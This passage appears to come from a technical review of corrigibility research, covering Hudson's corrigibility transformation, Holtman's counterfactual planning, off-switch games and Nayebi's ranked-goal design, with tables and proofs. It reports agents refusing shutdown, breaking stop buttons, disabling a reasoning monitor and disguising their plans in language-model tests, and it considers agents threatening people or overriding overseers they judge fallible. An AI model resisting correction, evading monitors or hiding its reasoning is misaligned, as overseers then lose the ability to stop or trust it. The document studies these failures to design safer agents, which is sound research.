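The guarantee covers only the incentive to prevent updates. If breaking the button doesn't lower the agent's score, the agent has no reason to prefer leaving it alone, so Hudson advises designers to make any disruption of the channel lower the score at least slightly. The agent will still break the button if doing so helps with the task, and Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect.

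### Extending the method to successors

An agent that accepts correction might still build machines that don't. To prevent this, Hudson also lets the agent reject updates to its successors for free, so that building correctable machines doesn't put the original goal at risk. The original goal is then modified with a penalty for building any agent that isn't corrigible or wouldn't pass corrigibility on:

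$$R_P(s,a,s')=Q_G^{\pi^*}(s,a)-\delta_P\cdot\mathbb I(a\in\mathcal A_{NRC})$$

*A_NRC* is the set of actions that build such agents. The penalty *δ_P* is larger than the difference between the best and worst values of *Q*, so no benefit to the task can outweigh it. Applying the transformation to this modified goal gives a goal that is corrigible and passes corrigibility on.

Unlike an indifferent agent, this one would give up some reward to put stop buttons on its machines, but only if designers had included building a machine without a button in the set. Hudson assumes that the set is known, and suggests approximating it for now as training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Relying on a known set is a serious weakness, because the transformation was supposed to spare designers from listing every way to avoid correction.

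The theorem for successors also measures performance by the modified goal instead of the original one, so it doesn't count what the agent gives up by building only correctable machines.

### Tests in gridworlds and on language models

In Hudson's first experiment, a simulated agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal worth 32. Each tile has a 90 per cent chance of shutting the agent down, and each has a button that disables it. One tile is a designated channel, whose shutdown request the agent can refuse. The other is undesignated, and the agent can avoid its effect only by disabling it beforehand. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated tile but leave the designated one working and obey it.

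Hudson trained five versions of the agent, each with 64 random seeds. The table gives the percentage of runs with each result when both tiles were active.

| Training | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 87.5 |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 | 85.9 |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9.4 | 75.0 | 10.9 | 85.9 |
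| Unable to refuse | 0 | 0 | 62.5 | 48.4 |
| Corrigibility Transformation | 89.1 | 0 | 3.1 | 10.9 |

The tile sends a shutdown request only 90 per cent of the time, and the transformed agent accepted shutdown almost that often. When the designated tile was off from the start, the transformed agent always reached the goal. The agent that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile instead, much as a reward maximiser breaks its button.

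The third row is harder to interpret. The reward was 128 for shutting down and 32 for reaching the goal, so an optimal agent would have sought shutdown. These agents first practised on paths where they rejected shutdown, and they apparently didn't learn to collect the larger reward. The transformation gives its bonus every time the agent chooses to accept, which is probably easier to learn from. Some of its advantage may therefore come from more frequent feedback.

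In the second experiment, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it usually triggers an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. The agent is supposed to ignore supervision when it picks fruit and accept the update when it comes. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent accepted an update, averaged over 32 rounds of training, for worlds with different amounts of fruit.

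| Training | Fruit on 60% of tiles | Fruit on 40% | Fruit on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Extra reward of 1 for an update | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Extra reward of 64 for an update | 96.4 | 88.0 | 74.4 |
| Unable to refuse | 30.0 | 47.9 | 64.5 |
| Corrigibility Transformation | 97.7 | 98.2 | 95.0 |

The agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, it picked 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit per run, while the standard agent picked 7.8. It also picked less ripe fruit. The large reward worked nearly as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but not when fruit was scarce.

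Hudson also tested three language models on 64 coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. In the prompt, he told them to do so and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and block their code if it detected the plan. When the models could disable the monitor and their goal was to pass without getting caught, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. With a prompt based on the transformation, they did so 1 per cent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

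This is weak evidence for the method, because the second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor." They may have just followed that instruction. Hudson notes that training models on the transformed goal would probably be more robust than prompting them, but the experiment didn't test this.

### When the imagined world and the real one differ

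Both designs have the agent plan as though correction won't interrupt its work, although it may. The agent therefore has no reason to choose methods that are safe to interrupt. Suppose it can repair an electricity network by a fast method, worth 10 if completed, or a slow one, worth 9. If people interrupt the fast method, the network fails, which is worth −50 to them. Interrupting the slow method is worth 0. An agent of either design chooses the fast method, because 10 is more than 9. But if people stop the agent 40 per cent of the time, the fast method is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−50) = −14 to them on average, while the slow one is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

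In Holtman's design, the difference between the two worlds can also affect how the agent expects people to behave. The people in its planning world are predictions based on real people, but the terminal they would use to correct the agent doesn't work. In simulations from his earlier work, they physically attacked the agent because they had no other way to correct it. An agent that foresees such an attack may prepare for it, although real people would use the terminal instead.

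If engineers can read the planning world, they can also edit it. Holtman suggests giving the imagined people powerful weapons or allies, so that the agent is less willing to start a fight. But he warns that this could make the agent with the terminal more dangerous, given how its imagined people behave. He prefers to remove some of people's real weapons from that agent's planning world, so that the agent doesn't know about them. He describes the terminal's emergency stop as one such invisible weapon.

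Hudson's agent must accurately predict what would happen if it refused an update, even though it should never refuse one once it is trained. Judging actions that an agent doesn't take is generally difficult. On most steps, though, nobody sends an update, so accepting and refusing lead to the same result and the agent learns about both. For the steps when someone does send an update, Hudson suggests letting some refusals take effect during training. The agent would then sometimes actually resist correction so that it could later predict the results of resisting.

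### Would these agents seek control?

Neither agent gains by persuading the overseer to send or withhold a correction, but both would still manipulate people if that helped with the task. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent with a stop button considers threatening to kill people unless they help it make paperclips. The threat is more likely to work if the agent first blocks their access to the button, so the agent has an indirect reason to take control of it.

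Like utility indifference, both designs give the agent no reason to maintain the correction channel. Holtman's agent is indifferent to the signal, so it might even dismantle its terminal and turn the metal into paperclips. He recommends putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a steady supply of scrap metal closer by.

Hudson suggests that the original goal could cover duties such as keeping the overseer informed. Designers could also include a bonus for a working button. The transformation would preserve that bonus, but the bonus would still give the agent a reason to acquire guards.

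To protect the agent's own computer, Holtman proposes a ring of sensors around it and a penalty whenever anything enters the ring. If *B* is the most the agent could gain by tampering, a penalty of 200*B* deters it even from a plan with a 99 per cent chance of avoiding detection, because the expected loss is 0.01 × 200*B* = 2*B*. But as with Holtman's earlier penalty for changes to the reward function, a very high penalty would make the agent build heavy defences, which might endanger bystanders.

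As an alternative, he suggests a trap, which is a button with a reward greater than *B* inside a ring with a lower penalty than the others. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the sensors should go for this button first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. The agent has no reason to disable the trap beforehand, because the world it plans in doesn't include the shutdown.

Hudson's agent can have a reason to resist people who use an undesignated channel. In the first gridworld, the intended behaviour included disabling the undesignated tile, which is useful against a saboteur. But the agent would do nothing to protect the designated channel from a storm, and if the storm destroyed it and the overseer tried to cut the power instead, the agent would have the same reason to stop the overseer.

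Planning as if it won't be interrupted can also make resources more attractive to an agent. Suppose an agent can build a factory that will become profitable in five years, but people intend to stop the agent after one. An agent that expected to be stopped wouldn't build it, but both designs let the agent plan for all five years. Hudson's agent is formally short-sighted, since its discount rate is 0, but this doesn't help because its reward is a prediction that already includes the distant future.

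Holtman offers two ways to limit this. One is to end the planning world after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent never develops abilities that take longer to become useful. The other is to calculate how much reward the agent expects in its planning world and stop the real agent if that figure exceeds a limit. Holtman treats the figure as a measure of the agent's power, whether that power comes from intelligence or resources. The agent has no reason to evade the limit, because the limit doesn't exist in its planning world.

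The limit applies only to power that helps the agent achieve its own goal, and it may take effect too late. If the agent builds a more capable machine and crosses the limit only after switching the machine on, the agent stops but the machine keeps running. The agent is unlikely to have given the machine its own limit, since that wouldn't have helped the agent reach its goal. In 2021, Holtman considered the general problem of stopping such machines unsolved.

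## Can uncertainty or ranked goals secure correction?

Under utility indifference and counterfactual planning, an agent gains nothing by interfering with its stop button, but it also has no use for the overseer's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. This robot can use the overseer's decision, because a press is evidence that its plan is bad. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design that rewards deference directly and ranks it above every other goal, rather than relying on uncertainty.

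### The value of asking first

In the off-switch game, a robot with a plan has three options. It can bypass the human and carry out the plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the off switch. Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and a robot that is off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the plan is good with probability *p*, the options are worth:

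- 20*p* − 10 for acting at once
- 0 for switching off
- 10*p* for waiting, if the human knows what the plan is worth and presses exactly when it is bad

At *p* = 0.5, waiting is worth 5 and the other two options are each worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot believes about the plan. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

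Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to accept correction only if the overseer's decision to press the stop button depends on the plan's value. In the running stop-button example, the overseer presses with probability 0.4 whatever the plan is worth, so a press carries no information about that value. A robot that expects random presses does at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching off as by leaving the decision to the overseer.

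People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*). For *p* of at least 1/2, the gain over acting at once is

$$\Delta = 10(p-e)-(20p-10)=10(1-p-e)$$

The robot therefore waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Human never wrong | Human wrong 5% of the time | Human wrong 20% of the time |
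|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they still find the same trade-off. Sometimes it seems right for the robot not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

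Designers could make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it defers more. But it would then be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of plans it has to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

A robot's uncertainty may not last. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. This is the *problem of fully updated deference*, described in an Arbital entry of that name.

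Suppose the robot starts at *p* = 0.5 and studies the human's past choices until it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good. If the human is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the gain from waiting falls from 4.5 to −0.4. Even if the robot waited and the human pressed the switch, the robot would still be 84 per cent sure by Bayes' rule that the plan was good, and would conclude that the press was probably a mistake.

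If the robot's 99 per cent is accurate, overriding the human is better for the human. But suppose the robot misreads the evidence, and the plans it is 99 per cent sure of are good only half the time. Acting on them is then worth 0 on average, while leaving the decision to the same fallible human would be worth 4.5. The robot can't detect this error from its own calculation, because that calculation uses the mistaken 99 per cent.

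### When both sides know something

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this condition and find that a robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, an assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows which operating system version is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code for each one.

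| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, because the code now also runs in the case worth +3.

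An assistant can defer less to a human who is better informed. A second example has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best arrangement is for the assistant always to ask and for the human to agree only on version 2.0. This arrangement is worth 1. If the human sees the whole number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run type A without asking and ask only about type B. This arrangement is worth 4/3, while always asking would be worth only 7/6.

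This is because asking also gives the human information. If the assistant asks only about type B, the human learns the type from the question, so they can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on the other two. A human who can't tell 1.0 from 1.1 can't use this information. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the assistant send a limited message before it acts can make it defer less.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make every decision. An assistant therefore never needs to defer to a human who knows nothing it doesn't, which is the same difficulty as fully updated deference. In all these games, the assistant's behaviour is best for the human by the game's own measure, but it becomes dangerous if that measure leaves out something the human cares about. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

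### Teaching a robot the goal in one action

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) considers a robot that is confident about the wrong goal. The robot and a person are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

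Suppose the person wants the low shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 0.2. A standard robot assumes that people simply build and don't try to signal anything. If the person places a block at the side, the robot reasons as follows:

1. Someone who wants the low shape has to place it there.
2. Someone who wants the tall shape would place it there half the time.
3. The probability of the low shape is therefore 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3, so the tall shape is still more likely.

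The robot puts the last block on top. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and fills in the side. The person gets the tall shape either way. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the low shape is below 1/3, no matter how rational it assumes people are.

The proposed robot assumes that people anticipate how the standard robot would respond, including its occasional mistakes. At one mistake rate, someone who wants the tall shape expects about 1.8 points from starting with a block on top and 1.3 from starting with one at the side. Someone who wants the low shape expects −0.2 from starting on top and 0.7 from starting at the side. The robot can therefore interpret a block on top as a request for the tall shape and a block at the side as a request for the low one, so the person can get either shape regardless of what the robot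 believed at first.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible team strategy if each goal has its own signalling actions, which nobody with a different goal would choose, and signalling does not make the result worse. They tested the method by calculating the robot's beliefs in the block example from many starting points, and it overcame the standard robot's limit.

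Their model has no off switch. "Corrigible" here means that the person can steer the robot to any goal on its list. Measured as empowerment, the person's choice of action has 0 bits of influence on the finished shape with the standard robot and 1 bit with the new one. But to steer the new robot, the person has to know the code or act as though they do. Someone who wants the tall shape but places the side block first, without thinking about the robot, will get the low shape, whereas the standard robot would have built the tall one.

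The method also makes the robot certain of the goal after one action. If the robot has misread that action, no later evidence can change its belief under Bayes' rule, so fully updated deference could arise almost at once outside the model.

### Nayebi's five goals

Nayebi's agent also plays the partially observable off-switch game, but it has five separate goals, each with its own score, and maximises the weighted total of those scores. The table gives example weights for a task worth between −10 and 10, with an impact penalty of either 0 or 1.

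| Goal | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off | 44 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the chance that the switch works stays the same, and less for any change | 43 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if a range of other goals stays as achievable as before, and less for any change | 21 |
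| Task | what the result is worth | 1 |

If *α₁* to *α₅* are the weights from top to bottom, *B* is the most the task can be worth and *c* is the smallest impact penalty that can occur, the weights must decrease down the list and satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

By the single-step theorem, an agent with such weights always waits, leaves the switch as it was, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. This covers every desideratum from 2015 except the one about successors.

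With the example weights, the agent always scores higher by waiting, whatever else it does. Its lowest score if it waits is 44 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −9, from lying, having a high impact and failing at the task. Its highest score if it doesn't wait is −44 + 22 + 10 = −12, from telling the truth and completing the task perfectly.

This agent defers even if it is certain and doesn't trust the human's judgement. It still waits at *p* = 1 with a human who is wrong 20 per cent of the time. This solves the problem of fully updated deference, but only by stipulating that deference earns the most points, so the agent would also defer to the toddler.

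The proof doesn't use the second goal, and the goal's weight doesn't appear in the three conditions. The proof assumes that waiting never affects the switch, so nothing has to outweigh the benefits of a plan that would damage the switch after the human approved it. With the example weights, a plan that made the switch 10 per cent less reliable would lose 4.3 points on the second goal, and a large enough gain on the task could make up for that.

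### Corrigible but harmful, helpful but not corrigible

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent, so neither guarantees the other. Suppose a plan is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. A perfectly corrigible agent asks for approval, gets it and carries out the harmful plan. Another agent might disable its off switch and carry out a plan that is always worth a little more than 0, which makes it beneficial but not corrigible.

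Nayebi therefore adds vigilance and caution, two of Carey and Everitt's conditions for shutdown instructability, to guarantee benefit. The five goals make the agent obedient, but the overseer still has to notice when a plan is bad.

### Learned goals and many rounds

A real agent would learn its goals imperfectly. For one round, Nayebi bounds the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact:

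$$\Pr(\text{failure})\le(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{score}})\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)$$

Here *ε*_plan is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and *ε*_score is the largest error in its learned total score. The three margins *Δ* are the agent's minimum gains from waiting, telling the truth and avoiding impact. With the example weights they are 3, 3 and 1, so a combined error of 0.03 allows a failure rate of up to 5 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the errors as averages (mean-squared errors), but the theorem requires a cap on the error in every possible situation, which machine learning rarely provides.

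The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. An agent might accept a loss now for better scores later, so each margin must be larger than anything the future could add:

$$\Delta_j>\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max},\qquad B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for discount rates *γ* up to 1/3 in the most favourable case, but the paper's own definitions appear to require *γ* to be below 1/11. Let *m* be the right-hand side of the condition. The third margin requires *α₄* to be above *m*, so the ranking requires *α₃* and *α₂* to be above *m*, and the first margin then requires *α₁* to be above 2*m*. *B*_max is therefore more than 5*m*, which is possible only if *γ* is less than 1/11. An agent with such a discount rate gives little weight to anything after its next action. For higher rates Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but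 clipping the whole score would shrink the margins too.

The failure bound also contains the factor 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …, with one term per round. For *γ* = 1/20 and ten rounds, this factor is about 5 × 10¹¹, so even tiny errors make the bound meaningless.

Two further results have similar problems. The first bounds the probability that a meter running from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none) ever passes a level *λ* in *T* rounds. As long as the agent avoids failures, the upper bound is exp(−*λ*²/2*T*), which is 96 per cent for a level of 0.9 and ten rounds. The second result guarantees a net benefit to the human only if every safe round is worth at least *B*, which is also the maximum, and the formula then allows no error.

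The theorem covers successors because Nayebi defines the action that creates them as one that passes on all five goals. This definition specifies what designers should build into that action, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to put stop buttons on machines it builds by other means.

### Checking an agent after tampering

An attacker might overwrite the five goals, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs the program and violates corrigibility if and only if the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict violations could therefore predict whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

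This rules out a universal test, but people may still be able to verify particular agents, especially ones built to be easy to check. Nayebi also proposes checking an agent over a limited number of steps by running it many times in simulation. This test is supposed to certify that a violation has probability 0, but it passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 1/4, so an agent that disobeyed in one run out of ten would usually pass.

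### Does the ranking permit unlimited guarding?

In Nayebi's proofs, access to the switch can be reduced only if the agent acts without approval, so the agent has nothing to guard the switch against. Otherwise, ranking access above low impact might let the agent surround its switch with guards, however much that harmed its surroundings. Nayebi doesn't discuss guards or outside threats such as storms.

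Suppose the switch works now, but a storm will leave it working with probability 0.5 unless the agent intervenes. The 2025 version of the design compares the switch's reliability after the agent's move with its present reliability. Nayebi's February 2026 workshop version compares the reliability after the move with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

| Situation and action | Chance the switch works afterwards | Score, 2025 version | Score, 2026 version |
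|---|---|---|---|
| Storm coming, do nothing | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Storm coming, install a guard | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Storm coming, sabotage the switch | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Switch already broken, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch already broken, repair it | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The 2025 formula gives the agent a reason to install guards, but only a limited number. At a weight of 43, the first guard is worth 19.4 points, the second 1.9 and the third 0.2. If each guard reduces task reward by 1 point and has no other effect, the agent scores highest with two.

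The agent would also ask the overseer before posting guards. If it waits for approval and the overseer refuses, it could lose up to 84 points: 43 on access to the switch, 21 on impact and 20 on the task. Acting without approval loses 88 on deference alone. The same comparison holds for any weights that meet Nayebi's conditions, so in a single round the ranking prevents unapproved guarding and leaves the number of guards up to the overseer.

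Over many rounds, the short horizon limits guarding even more. With *γ* below 1/11, the penalty from a storm three rounds away is discounted to less than a thousandth of its full size, so the agent wouldn't give up even 1 point to prepare for it.

Under the 2026 formula, guarding the switch scores the same as sabotaging it, so the agent has no reason to do either. Nayebi adopts a similar rule for one part of the impact penalty, which applies whether the agent's action makes a shutdown press more or less likely.

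Both versions also penalise repairs, although the original informal description of corrigibility included repairing broken safety measures. An agent with the example weights would lose 43 points for mending a broken switch, even if the overseer approved.
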